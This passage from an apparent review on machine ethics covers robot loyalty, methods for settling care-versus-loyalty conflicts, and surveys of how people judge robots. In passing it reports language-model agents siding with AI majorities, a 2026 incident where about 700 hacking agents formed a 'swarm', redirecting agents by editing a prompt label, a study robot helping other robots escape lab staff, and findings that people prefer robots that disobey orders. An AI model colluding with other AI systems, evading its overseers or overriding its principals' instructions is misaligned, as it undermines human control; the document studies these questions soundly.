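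The argument from special duties is stronger, but it doesn't show that a robot should value its own patient above other people, as its defenders may want. An impartial person can also favour assigning each patient to a particular robot, because patients do better when somebody is responsible for each of them. The robot then has to do its own patient's tasks first, but it can still value everyone equally. The two designs differ when resources run short. If each dose of a drug did the same amount of good, a robot that weighted its patient's welfare at 0.5 and a stranger's at 0.2 would take two doses from the next bed to give its own patient one. A robot with an assigned responsibility and a rule against harming others would not take them.

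Defenders of partiality can reply that a carer who treats devotion as a job assignment lacks something patients value. That may be true of human carers, but it is less clear that a patient gains anything from a robot that would take from the patient in the next bed. A more troubling problem is that assigned responsibility helps only people who have a robot assigned to them. If wealthy households own most of the robots, devoted robots will mostly serve the wealthy, even if none ever harms an outsider.

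### Loyalty to a user, a team of machines and a nation

The case for loyalty is strongest when a machine is loyal to its user, since its purpose is usually to help that person. Designers still have to decide who the user is. A hospital may own the robot, a patient may depend on it and a relative may give it instructions, and their interests can conflict.

They also have to separate a user's interests from a user's opinions. Giving more weight to the interests can make a robot more helpful, but doing the same with opinions makes it more likely to accept the user's mistakes, much as the models in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues accepted wrong answers from their own group. For example, a robot should disagree with a patient who misremembers a dose.

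Loyalty to a user should also be transferable, for example when someone sells the robot. Chen's agents mostly adopted the new group's label after moving. The same behavior in a robot would make both resale and theft easy. If a line in the prompt determines whom the robot serves, anyone who can edit that line can redirect the robot. Soffer and colleagues recommend that systems verify identities externally rather than rely on the label an agent has been given.

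The case for making machines loyal to their own team is much weaker. A warehouse company wants its robots to finish their share of the work and warn one another of obstacles, but a reward for the fleet's total output already encourages both. Adding an in-group preference gives robots a reason to trust a faulty robot because it belongs to the fleet. It could also lead machines to side with one another against people. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested already followed a wrong majority of AI systems more often than a wrong majority of humans.

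Del Giudice and colleagues describe a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board. Soffer and colleagues add that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to conform. Group loyalty may not have caused the hacking, but the incident shows that machines outside the laboratory can develop a group identity that nobody designed, in a setting where their operators would have wanted at least some of them to refuse.

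National loyalty is the hardest kind to justify in a machine. Citizens can justify putting compatriots first by their shared institutions, taxes and mutual obligations, but a robot has these ties only through its owner. With the weights in the earlier example, a rescue robot whose in-group was its country would treat a compatriot first unless a foreigner's injury was more than two and a half times as serious. Most people would expect it to go by the severity of the injury. A manufacturer would also have to give the same model a different loyalty in each country where it was sold.

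Governments may still want such machines, especially in their armed forces, although a military robot that follows orders is deferring to authority and needn't prefer its compatriots. The experiments with language-model agents defined groups by colour, model family and whether members were AI or human, not by nationality. If Chen's explanation also holds for countries, an agent's treatment of foreigners would depend less on the nationality given in its prompt than on how it had seen its compatriots treat them.

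## Conflicts between foundations and ways to settle them

Loyalty is hardest to handle when it conflicts with care. Suppose a maintenance robot works with a crew at a chemical plant. A valve is leaking, and the fumes will injure a neighbour unless somebody tells the safety inspector. The crew has agreed to keep quiet until it has fixed the valve. The robot can prevent harm to an outsider only by betraying its team.

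### Weighted sums

The formula that Sagar used for the text-adventure agent gives an immediate answer. Reporting the leak shows the virtue of care and the vice of betrayal, so it gets a moral value of

−10 × (loyalty weight − care weight)

Staying silent has a value of 0 if it has no label. The table uses the profiles Sagar took from American questionnaire averages. The last column assumes the robot chooses between the two options as Sagar's agent does, with each extra point of value multiplying the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7.

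| Profile | Loyalty weight | Care weight | Value of reporting | Chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.173 | 0.262 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Moderate | 0.185 | 0.237 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Equal | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 50% |
| Conservative | 0.202 | 0.195 | −0.07 | 48% |

A robot that always took the better option would report the leak with liberal weights and stay silent with conservative ones. The conservative result depends on a difference of 0.007 between two weights. If the five questionnaire scores average 3 on their scale of 0 to 5, this difference is about a tenth of a point, so a slightly different sample of conservatives could reverse the robot's choice. Choosing partly at random makes the switch less abrupt, but then even a robot with liberal weights leaves the neighbour to be injured almost three times in ten.

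The result depends on the labels as much as on the weights. If silence is labelled as both harm and loyalty, its value for the liberal robot is −0.89, and the gap between the options doubles to 1.78. Sagar's labels also don't account for severity, so preventing the neighbour's cough counts as much as saving the neighbour's life. If serious harm counted three times as much as betrayal, the value of reporting for the conservative robot would rise from −0.07 to 3.83, and the political profile would hardly matter.

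As in the text games, a virtue can also offset a vice. The liberal robot would betray its crew for even the smallest act of care. It would also stay silent if it earned 2 points for finishing the shift without an inspection.

### Strict rankings

A strict ranking prevents such trade-offs. If care ranks first, the robot considers loyalty only when its options are equally good for care, so it reports the leak however serious the betrayal.

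*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this idea. Its basic unit is the norm, such as "do not push people". Each norm consists of a pattern of behaviour or outcome, a label marking the pattern as required or forbidden, and a function that measures how far a policy shows it. Each norm also has a force, which is a unique whole number, and sorting the norms by force produces a morality chain. A policy scores between 0 and 1 on each norm, where 1 is full compliance.

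The morality metric is a weighted average of these scores. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each norm above it is

(sum of all the weights below + 1) ÷ β

where β is the resolution, the smallest difference in a score that should count. With β at 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1, and three get 20,200, 200 and 1. Improving the top score of three by 0.01 is then worth 202, just more than the 201 available from full compliance with both of the others. A ranking of all five foundations would give the top one a weight of about 206 million.

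If preventing injury ranks above loyalty, reporting the leak scores 200/201, or 0.995, and silence scores 0.005. Reversing the order swaps the scores. The designer no longer needs exact weights, only an order, but has to justify that order for every situation the robot will meet.

The metric isn't quite a strict ranking. Suppose reporting lowers the chance of injury by only 0.4 percentage points. The gain is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8, less than the 1 lost through betrayal, so silence scores higher. That may be sensible, but the cut-off depends on how the designer scales harm. If the harm score is the share of 1,000 nearby residents who stay safe, saving one of them raises it by only 0.001. That adds 0.2 to the total, which is still less than 1, so the robot stays silent and lets the neighbour die.

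Above the cut-off, the ranking is too rigid. A robot that puts all harm above loyalty would betray its crew to reduce the risk of a mild headache by one percentage point. This is an example of what Avataneo and colleagues call moral overdrive, in which one moral term outweighs everything else. Ranking serious injury and minor harm separately helps. If serious injury is weighted at 20,200, betrayal at 200 and minor harm at 1, the robot reports a dangerous leak but not one that only causes a bad smell. The designer then has to define the boundary between minor harm and serious injury.

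Rosen and colleagues suggest chains for several dozen familiar dilemmas, as illustrations that are not part of the benchmark. For whistleblowing, which resembles the leak case, they rank the public interest above loyalty to the organisation. But for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the resistance and looking after his ailing mother, they list duty to family and duty to society without ranking them. They acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

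### Training agents to follow a ranking

The benchmark has 98 problems, which place different mixes of people, animals and robots in 11 layouts. All are versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The agent, a robot on a grid, earns 100 points for reaching a goal square and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. On the way it can pull levers that redirect trolleys, or push someone into a trolley's path.

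In the experiments, the agents' moral objectives came from four ranked chains of norms. One minimises harm to people, then animals, then robots. Another ranks a ban on directly harming a person above minimising the number of people harmed, and repeats the pair for animals and robots. The remaining two add the agent's own safety near the bottom. All the norms concern harm, so the benchmark tests rankings within care, not conflicts between care and loyalty.

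The table gives each method's average morality score over the 14 combinations of chain and layout that Rosen and colleagues report, along with its lowest score.

| Learning method | What it does with the moral cost | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a moral penalty | Subtracts the cost from the task reward | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | Restricts each update to keep the cost under a limit | 0.74 | 0.47 |
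| Random actions | Ignores it | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty during training to meet a limit | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard method) | Ignores it | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The agent trained only on the task learned to protect itself and almost completely failed to protect people under the chain that simply minimises harm. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random behaviour in every layout under that chain. CPO and the agent with the penalty protected people well but often sacrificed themselves, as a ranking with people at the top requires. Both scored lowest in Switch7, one of the more complex layouts.

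Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe learning methods often fail to handle ranked norms. One reason may be that the researchers trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero. In one problem, a trolley will kill five people unless the robot diverts it towards three others or pushes a bystander in front of it. Every option has a cost above zero, so no policy can meet the limit.

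The most successful method was an ordinary weighted sum with a penalty of 50 times the moral cost. This suggests that the 0.5-point penalty Hendrycks and colleagues used was too small.

The scores need careful interpretation. In the problem with five, three and one, the chain that forbids direct harm favours pulling the lever. With the paper's example weights, pulling it scores 0.997 and doing nothing scores 0.995, so two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002. The metric can also reward incompetence. In one layout with self-sacrifice, random actions scored 0.96 and CPO only 0.85, probably because an agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone.

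### Constraints

Constraints on what the robot may do need no weights or ranking unless they conflict. If the robot at the plant is banned from both betrayal and allowing preventable injury, it has no permitted action, because reporting breaks the first ban and staying silent breaks the second. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that constrained models cannot express an order among objectives. The designer would have to rank the bans by adding a rule about which one gives way.

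The constraint on moral scores proposed in *Ethics in Action* would avoid the deadlock if all the scores shared one limit, but a virtue could then offset a vice again.

The table shows how three of these designs handle variations on the leak.

| Situation | Weighted sum, liberal weights | Care ranked strictly first | Ban on betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting is certain to prevent the injury | Report | Report | Stay silent |
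| Reporting has a one in ten chance of preventing it | Stay silent | Report | Stay silent |
| Reporting is certain to prevent it, but silence earns 2 points | Stay silent | Report | Stay silent |

The second row assumes that the robot multiplies the value of care by the chance of success. With liberal weights, reporting gains 2.62 points for care and loses 1.73 for betrayal, so the robot reports only if the chance is above 66%. Most people would probably report a dangerous leak at much lower odds. Of the three options, the ban is worst for the neighbour, but it is the only one under which the crew can be sure the robot will stay silent.

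### Designing rewards so that ethical behaviour wins

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues looked for rewards under which a learner that simply maximises its total will behave ethically. Their robot has a task reward and an ethical reward. The ethical reward subtracts 1 for each norm the robot violates and adds up to 1 for a praiseworthy action. The robot maximises

task reward + w × ethical reward

and an algorithm finds how large w has to be.

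In one example game, two agents walk to work and litter blocks one agent's path. That agent can throw the litter aside, which may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. It gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step before that. Only three behaviors are ever optimal in this game.

| Behaviour | Task total | Ethical total | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
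| Throw the litter anywhere | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Obey the norm against hitting, but do no more | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Carry the litter to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

At w = 7, the last two behaviours both total 2.27, and any larger weight favours the bin. With w at 7.1, an agent using a simple learning method settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 rounds. The algorithm lists the behaviours that are optimal for some weight, takes the two with the highest ethical totals and calculates the weight at which the more ethical one overtakes the other. This is clearly better than choosing the weight by hand or copying it from earlier experiments. It requires a model of everything the agent could do, which a designer has for a small grid but not for a chemical plant.

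Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever some behaviour obeys every norm and is as praiseworthy as possible. The leak case does not meet this condition, because the robot cannot both protect the neighbour and stay loyal to the crew. The researchers set such dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a human would. But a manufacturer may sell thousands of copies of a robot, and all of them would make the same mistake.

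A designer could still apply the method by treating care as the moral value and loyalty as part of the task. If silence earns the robot 10 points, and reporting earns 4 points plus an ethical reward of 1 weighted by w, the robot reports when w is above 6. The designer has settled the conflict in advance by counting only care as moral.

Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, applied the method to a program that asks players survey questions during a game. In tests with simulated players, the program learned to ask respectfully while still collecting information. The 2022 paper handled one moral value at a time. It proposed adding more by ranking them, which would bring back the difficulties of strict rankings.

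More recently, researchers have tried to learn the weights from behaviour. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a program that uses what agents do, and which of two courses of action they prefer, to infer what each value means in that setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The team tested it on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

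Choices are a better source of weights than a political survey because they show how people trade one value against another, which questionnaire scores do not. However, many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and in the road network the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. A robot with no examples of people choosing between a colleague and a stranger would have little basis for weighing loyalty against care.

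### Voting among moral theories

People disagree about which moral theory is right, so the agent in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) assigns each theory a credence, or degree of belief, with all credences adding up to 1. The agent could multiply each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence and add the results, but this works only if the theories share a scale. If one theory scores actions out of 10 and another out of 100, the second gets ten times the influence at equal credence just because its scale is larger.

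They therefore treated the theories as voters whose influence depends only on credence, and tried two voting systems. In Nash voting, every theory has the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns to spend its budget to its own advantage, as a player in a game would.

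Variance voting rules out tactical voting because the agent uses each theory's actual scores. The agent divides these scores by how much they vary between actions, averaged over all the situations it encounters. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where its scores vary more than usual.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting and variance voting on trolley problems, with a utilitarian theory that counts everyone harmed and a deontological one that counts only harm the agent causes. In one problem, the agent could push one person onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing, while diverting was a reasonable compromise. Nash voting almost always chose the option favoured by the theory with the higher credence, even if its lead was tiny, whereas variance voting chose the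 compromise when the credences were close. In a single classic trolley problem, the number of people on the track affected the choice under variance voting but not under Nash voting.

In the leak example, the robot could also warn the neighbour without saying where the fumes come from. This warning would be less reliable than a report and would partly break the crew's agreement.

| Option | Score for care | Score for loyalty |
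|---|---|---|
| Report the leak | 0 | −10 |
| Warn the neighbour anonymously | −2 | −2 |
| Stay silent | −10 | 0 |

Nash voting makes the robot report if its credence in care is above 50% and stay silent if it is below. Variance voting makes it give the anonymous warning at any credence between 20% and 80%, so small differences in a survey would rarely change what it does. This is an advantage over the two-option weighted sum, but most of the advantage comes from having a middle option, which a weighted sum with these scores would also choose.

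Variance voting is flawed because an option that neither theory would ever choose can still change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this by adding a "doomsday" option that harms a great many people. Suppose the agent always faces the same choice between a track with one person and a track with ten. Without the doomsday option, it diverts the trolley towards the one person if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the option, the credence has to be above 77%. Doomsday is so bad by utilitarian standards that it stretches the scale, and the difference between one death and ten counts for much less. In the same way, a robot that would have reported the leak might stay silent because blowing up the plant is also an available option.

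Nash voting did not have this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of this kind has some such defect unless one voter decides everything, so a designer can only choose which defects to accept.

Voting also fits moral foundations awkwardly. Credences make sense for rival theories, of which at most one may be true, but someone who values both care and loyalty isn't unsure which of them is real. It is easier to interpret the credences as the share of affected people who hold each foundation. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest surveying those people, which would make the result depend on averages again.

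### Reasons and a moral judge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that settles conflicts using rules that link a fact to an obligation, rather than by assigning numbers to moral concerns. The rules are based on the work of the philosopher John Horty. In the test world, a robot carries a package over a narrow bridge. If a person is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off. If a person is in the water, it must rescue them. These obligations conflict when someone on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning.

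The robot gathers the rules whose conditions are met and checks whether any action satisfies them all. If none does, it follows the higher-priority rule of the conflicting pair, or picks one at random if the pair has no set priority. When only prohibitions apply, a filter removes the forbidden actions and the robot continues its delivery. When the robot has a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separately trained policy takes over.

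The priorities come from a moral judge, which can be a person, a group or a program. If the robot acts wrongly, the judge names the obligation the robot violated and the reason for it. The robot adds the corresponding rule if it was missing and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

The robot at the plant might have one rule for keeping the crew's secrets and another for protecting people in danger. The first time the rules conflict, it chooses at random. Suppose it stays silent about a leak, and the judge replies that it should have reported the leak because the neighbour was in danger. From that one correction, the robot learns to put danger to a person above secrecy without needing a set of weights, and it can give that reason when the crew complains.

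The weakness is that the robot ranks kinds of reason regardless of how much is at stake. After learning from a serious leak that danger outranks secrecy, it will also betray the crew over a one-in-a-million risk of a rash, until the judge teaches it a narrower rule. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a limitation. The robot's random first choice is also worrying, because the judge's correction comes too late for the first neighbour. And the robot's priorities can be no better than its judge's, so it will learn to keep secrets if the crew's manager is the judge.

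In early tests, Dargasz's robot learned its rules and priorities from feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also compares it with an agent trained by the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, and argues that such an agent can learn a priority that fits only the situations it trained on, whereas a rule about people in the water applies wherever somebody is in the water.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extended the design to almost any kind of AI agent, including language models. They object to "flattening", or combining moral limits and practical goals in a single policy. When such a policy produces a bad decision, nobody can tell whether the error was moral or practical, or correct one part without affecting the other.

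In GRACE, a separate moral module uses explicit logic to work out which types of action are permissible, and the original agent chooses the most effective action among them. A guard then blocks anything that doesn't comply. One example is an AI therapist that must keep a patient's confidences but may have to break one if the patient is at risk of self-harm. A moral advisor, who could be an overseer or a committee of experts, corrects the moral module case by case.

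The hard step is connecting the logic to behaviour. The moral module uses descriptions such as "disclose the risk", while the agent produces words or movements, so the system needs a way to determine whether a particular sentence counts as disclosure. There are two small implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but Jahn and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to future work. The case for GRACE therefore rests mostly on its being easier to inspect and challenge.

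### Robots with different moral profiles

Conflicts between foundations become harder to settle when several robots must act together and their owners have given them different profiles. Suppose the alarm at the plant works only if two robots trigger it at the same time. A robot that triggers it alone betrays the crew without helping the neighbour. The table uses Sagar's weights again.

| Outcome | Value for the liberal robot | Value for the conservative robot |
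|---|---|---|
| Both trigger the alarm | 0.89 | −0.07 |
| Only this robot triggers it | −1.73 | −2.02 |
| This robot does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Even two liberal robots may fail to act. Both want the alarm to sound, but each will trigger it only if it thinks the other is more than 66% likely to do the same. A conservative partner is better off doing nothing whatever the liberal robot does, so a liberal robot that knows this also does nothing. The neighbour is then injured because of a preference worth 0.07 points, although sounding the alarm would have gained the two robots a combined 0.82 points.

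The robots could add up their values and follow the total. But then a manufacturer could win every such decision by multiplying its robots' values by a thousand. A majority vote prevents this but ignores how much each robot has at stake. If one liberal robot shares the decision with two conservative ones, the majority votes for silence, while the total of 0.75 favours the alarm. Variance voting among the robots would be a compromise. It removes differences of scale, and because it averages over many situations, it could still reflect that the conservative robots have very little at stake in this one.

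Strict rankings are harder to combine. Suppose three robots rank their concerns as follows:

- Robot A: care, loyalty, authority
- Robot B: loyalty, authority, care
- Robot C: authority, care, loyalty

Two of the three robots put care above loyalty, two put loyalty above authority, and two put authority above care. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no ranking to follow, even though each robot has a clear one. Reason-based robots could avoid this by sharing a moral judge, but robots with different owners would probably have different judges.

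Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues see learned weights as a step towards agents that negotiate for people with different values. In the alarm case, the liberal robot could offer to do some of its partner's work, worth 0.1 points to each of them. The partner would then have a net gain of 0.03 points and the liberal robot 0.79, so both would trigger the alarm. Such a deal is possible only because a weighted sum lets other gains offset a betrayal. A robot that ranked loyalty strictly first would refuse any offer, and if the alarm needed the whole crew, one such robot could prevent it from sounding.

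## How people judge robots that uphold or violate each foundation

The crew, the neighbour and the owner will judge the robot at the chemical plant whatever it does about the leak. Researchers study such judgments by presenting people with a robot that keeps or breaks a moral norm and asking how good the act was, how much blame the robot deserves and whether they trust it. The answers help a designer predict whether people will accept a robot, but they can't show that the robot acted rightly, because a majority can approve of an injustice. Most of the answers also come from people who read a short story or watched a video and had nothing to lose if the robot chose badly.

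### A robot called Ray

The broadest test covers all six foundations, including liberty. In an online survey, 402 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, sex and politics watched videos of an agent called Ray. Some saw a humanoid robot, and others saw a young woman who gave the same answers. A narrator put seven dilemmas to Ray, one for each foundation and one with no moral content. For each participant, Ray either upheld every norm or violated every one. Participants rated how good each answer was and how responsible Ray was for it, then rated Ray's mind, moral capacity and trustworthiness.

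For all six foundations, participants rated upholding the norm as better than violating it. Whether Ray was a robot or a woman made almost no difference to the ratings. These results give some support to designers such as Kuipers and Sagar, who listed a separate rule or weight for each foundation, since people seem to mind when a robot violates any of them.

Participants who rated Ray's answers more favorably also trusted Ray more and were more willing to attribute a mind and moral capacity to Ray. A weighted combination of the answer ratings shared 78% of its variance with a weighted combination of the ratings of Ray when Ray was a robot, and 84% when Ray was a woman. Every foundation contributed, but the survey can't show which one matters most for trust. Ray either upheld every foundation or violated every one, so someone who distrusted the bad Ray may have been reacting to the harm, the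 cheating or both. A study could separate these effects by making Ray, for example, caring but disloyal.

In a smaller laboratory version, 92 residents of a city in the American southwest read the dilemmas aloud in person to the robot Ray, which a hidden operator controlled. Most results were similar, but participants rated loyal and disloyal answers about equally, and loyalty had little or no influence on trust. The loyalty dilemma itself may explain this, since 46% of participants connected it with another foundation.

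Fairness was the only foundation on which the robot's and the woman's ratings clearly differed. On a seven-point scale, the fair robot scored 6.3 and the fair woman 4.9, while the unfair robot scored 2.1 and the unfair woman 4.4. People may hold robots to a higher standard of fairness, but the dilemma also touched on workers losing their jobs, which is a more sensitive subject when a robot is talking. The comparison is also weak because only 34 people met the woman, all after the robot sessions had ended.

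In the laboratory, participants trusted the woman less if she behaved badly and they held her responsible for it. They trusted the robot less if it behaved badly, whether or not they held it responsible. They trusted the robot most when they thought it had behaved well but deserved little of the credit. A manufacturer therefore can't expect to keep people's trust by explaining that a robot's bad behaviour was somebody else's fault.

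### The same wrong by a person and by a machine

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) compared acts by people and machines rather than their answers. In the second of its two experiments, 281 people read six one-sentence scenes, one for each foundation. Each scene had one version with a human wrongdoer and another with a machine, such as a robot mascot that boos its own school's team or a morgue robot that leaves its spare battery charging on a corpse. Participants rated how wrong the act was and chose the norm it violated, if any. The table shows how often they chose the norm that the scene was meant to violate.

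| Violation | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 65% | 69% |
| Unfairness | 71% | 77% |
| Betrayal | 44% | 49% |
| Subversion | 21% | 56% |
| Degradation | 43% | 50% |
| Oppression | 34% | 53% |

Only the differences for subversion and oppression were statistically significant. In one subversion scene, a robot turns its back and moves away while its user questions its work. In another, a smart home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service. Participants saw nothing wrong in 39% of their ratings of such scenes, compared with 18% when a person did the same to a boss. Maninger and Shank suggest this is because people don't see machines as members of a hierarchy.

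Participants rated the acts about equally wrong whether machines or people committed them, averaging 3.41 for machines and 3.56 for people on a five-point scale, but they blamed machines much less (2.34 against 3.88). They considered 44% of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 82% of the people's, and thought the machines much less able to have changed the outcome. After adjusting for such differences, Maninger and Shank found no remaining gap in blame for harm, but participants still blamed machines less than people for betrayal and more for unfairness.

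In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) also found that people judged the same acts as more wrong, intentional and blameworthy when a human did them than when an AI did. Showing participants both versions of a scene made no significant difference, so the gap doesn't seem to arise because people overlook the comparison. Many participants explained that the AI was only doing what its programmers had told it to.

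He, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied loyalty and authority in *Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics*. They had 40 students in Shenzhen rate betrayals and acts of subversion from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral) while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Betrayals averaged 1.50 when a human committed them and 1.64 when an AI did, and the gap for subversion was similarly small. An early brain response that the researchers link to moral intuition was also weaker for AIs. Students who cared more about authority judged subversion by humans more harshly, but concern for authority did not predict how students judged subversion by an AI. The researchers think this is because few people have seen an AI hold a low rank in an organisation.

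The survey about Ray fits this pattern for wrongness but not for responsibility, since participants held the robot about as responsible as the woman. A talking humanoid may seem more accountable than other machines. Ray had a face and gave reasons for its answers, while Maninger and Shank's machines included a weight-loss kiosk and an automated voting booth. However, in their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. When a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, though, people blame the driver more. People are also less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they don't suspect the machine of intending to.

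A violation isn't acceptable just because people assign little blame for it. If people hardly notice when a machine undermines someone's authority, it could keep doing so without any backlash. Maninger and Shank also worry that blaming a robot for an injury may shield the company that built it.

### Obedience as a robot's form of authority

Designers who want a robot to respect authority mostly mean that it should obey its user or supervisor. Whether people want a robot to obey seems to depend on what it is told to do. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, uses a story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses to take medicine. The doctor has told the nurse, who is a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has information that the medicine would help but isn't absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or respects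 the refusal. Forcing the patient fits authority and one reading of care, while respecting the refusal protects the patient's autonomy, which is closest to the liberty foundation.

Four experiments included 2,150 people, who each read one version of a scenario about a nurse and rated the nurse on ten items. The researchers averaged these ratings into an approval score from 1 to 7. People consistently approved less of a robot nurse that used force than of a human nurse who did.

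| Participants | Version of the story | Robot's shortfall in approval when the nurse used force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Finland | Basic story | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Competent nurse | 0.58 |
| | Incompetent nurse | 0.68 |
| 267 library visitors in Finland | Patient's health is unchanged the next day | 0.56 |
| | Patient dies the next day of a sudden illness | 0.70 |

When the nurse disobeyed and respected the refusal, people approved of the robot and the human about equally. The fourth experiment, with 500 people, replaced the human doctor with an AI in half of the stories. People again approved less of the robot that used force than of the human who did, whichever doctor gave the order. This result is fairly robust, since it doesn't depend on people thinking the robot incompetent, on a bad outcome or on whether a human gave the order.

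A human nurse's reputation affected whether people wanted the nurse to obey. They approved of an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points more for obeying the doctor than for disobeying, presumably because they trusted the doctor's judgment more. They showed no such preference for an incompetent robot. This should trouble designers, because obedience is usually the fallback for a machine whose judgment is unreliable.

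Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because in every version the robot respected the patient by disobeying the doctor. People may have approved of the respect and only tolerated the disobedience. A story in which the doctor orders the robot nurse to leave the patient alone, and it forces the medicine on the patient anyway, would separate the two. A story in which the patient will die without the medicine would test how far the preference for autonomy holds when it conflicts with care.

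An anthropologist on the team also read the story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Many were so alarmed by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Two-thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible, and several said that a human nurse could at least ask the doctor for a reason and pass it on. This supports Kuipers's view that a moral robot must be able to explain itself. It also suggests that people object partly because they can't argue with the robot, and a designer could let them do so without altering the robot's moral weights.

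Similarly, in experiments by Bertram Malle that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, people blamed an AI less than a human pilot for refusing an order to launch a missile strike. Malle attributes this to people seeing an AI as less a part of the chain of command than a human pilot. This explanation fits the low rate at which Maninger and Shank's participants recognised subversion by machines.

People accept obedience when the order seems harmless. In *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots*, Wasielewska (2021) asked 40 Polish students about Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself. The students read three stories about robots and three matching ones about humans, and rated how right each character's behaviour was. The table shows the average ratings, converted so that 5 means full approval.

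| Story | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| A carer hits a thief who is trying to steal an old man's medicine | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| A surgeon obeys an order to hand over an operation to a less able colleague | 3.55 | 3.25 |
| A soldier abandons a mission to avoid capture | 3.18 | 3.83 |

Most students approved of the robot surgeon's obedience, often because they assumed that the head of the hospital had a good reason and that the patient's life was not at risk. Most also approved of the robot carer, which broke the first law. So they didn't want an absolute ban on harming people, though a designer might consider that the safest constraint. Students' judgments of robots and humans differed significantly only in the soldier's story, where they were less willing to let the soldier save itself if it was a robot.

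Wasielewska also compared these ratings with the students' own moral foundations. Students with higher loyalty scores supported Asimov's laws for robots more strongly (r = 0.38), while those who put care and fairness furthest above the other three foundations supported the laws less (r = −0.32). Authority scores were not significantly related to support, although one of the three laws requires obedience. These correlations are weak evidence, because with 40 students and a dozen possible correlations, one or two could easily reach significance by chance.

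### Robots that take sides

Such studies give designers the least guidance on loyalty. Earlier research found that people sometimes favour a robot from their own group over a human from another, but designers also need to know how people react to a robot's own loyalty.

In a bachelor-level project at Radboud University, *Can Robots Gain Appreciation by Mimicking Moral Values?*, Jongen (2019) tested whether people prefer a robot that shares their view of loyalty. Eighteen people filled in a questionnaire about loyalty and then talked to Job, a 60-centimetre humanoid robot. Job said that it was friends with the other robots in the laboratory and asked the participant to be its friend too. It then revealed that some of the robots were planning to escape, against the wishes of the laboratory assistants. In one version Job helped them, and in the other it reported them. Jongen alternated the two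 versions rather than matching them to participants' answers, so some participants met a robot whose loyalty matched their own and others did not.

Three participants declined to be Job's friend, and Jongen left them out of the main analysis. Among the other 15, neither Job's choice nor its match with the participant significantly affected trust, and each explained only about 1% of the variation. Participants who placed more value on loyalty trusted Job less, whatever it did. The results for liking were not significant either. An analysis of all 18 participants showed a large effect opposite to the one Jongen had predicted, in which people who valued loyalty preferred the robot that betrayed its friends.

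Jongen's best explanation is that these participants thought Job owed its loyalty to the assistants, which would make the informer the loyal one. The questions about trust also confused some participants. The experiment is far too small to rule out that matching a robot's moral profile to its owner's increases trust, but it provides no evidence that it does.

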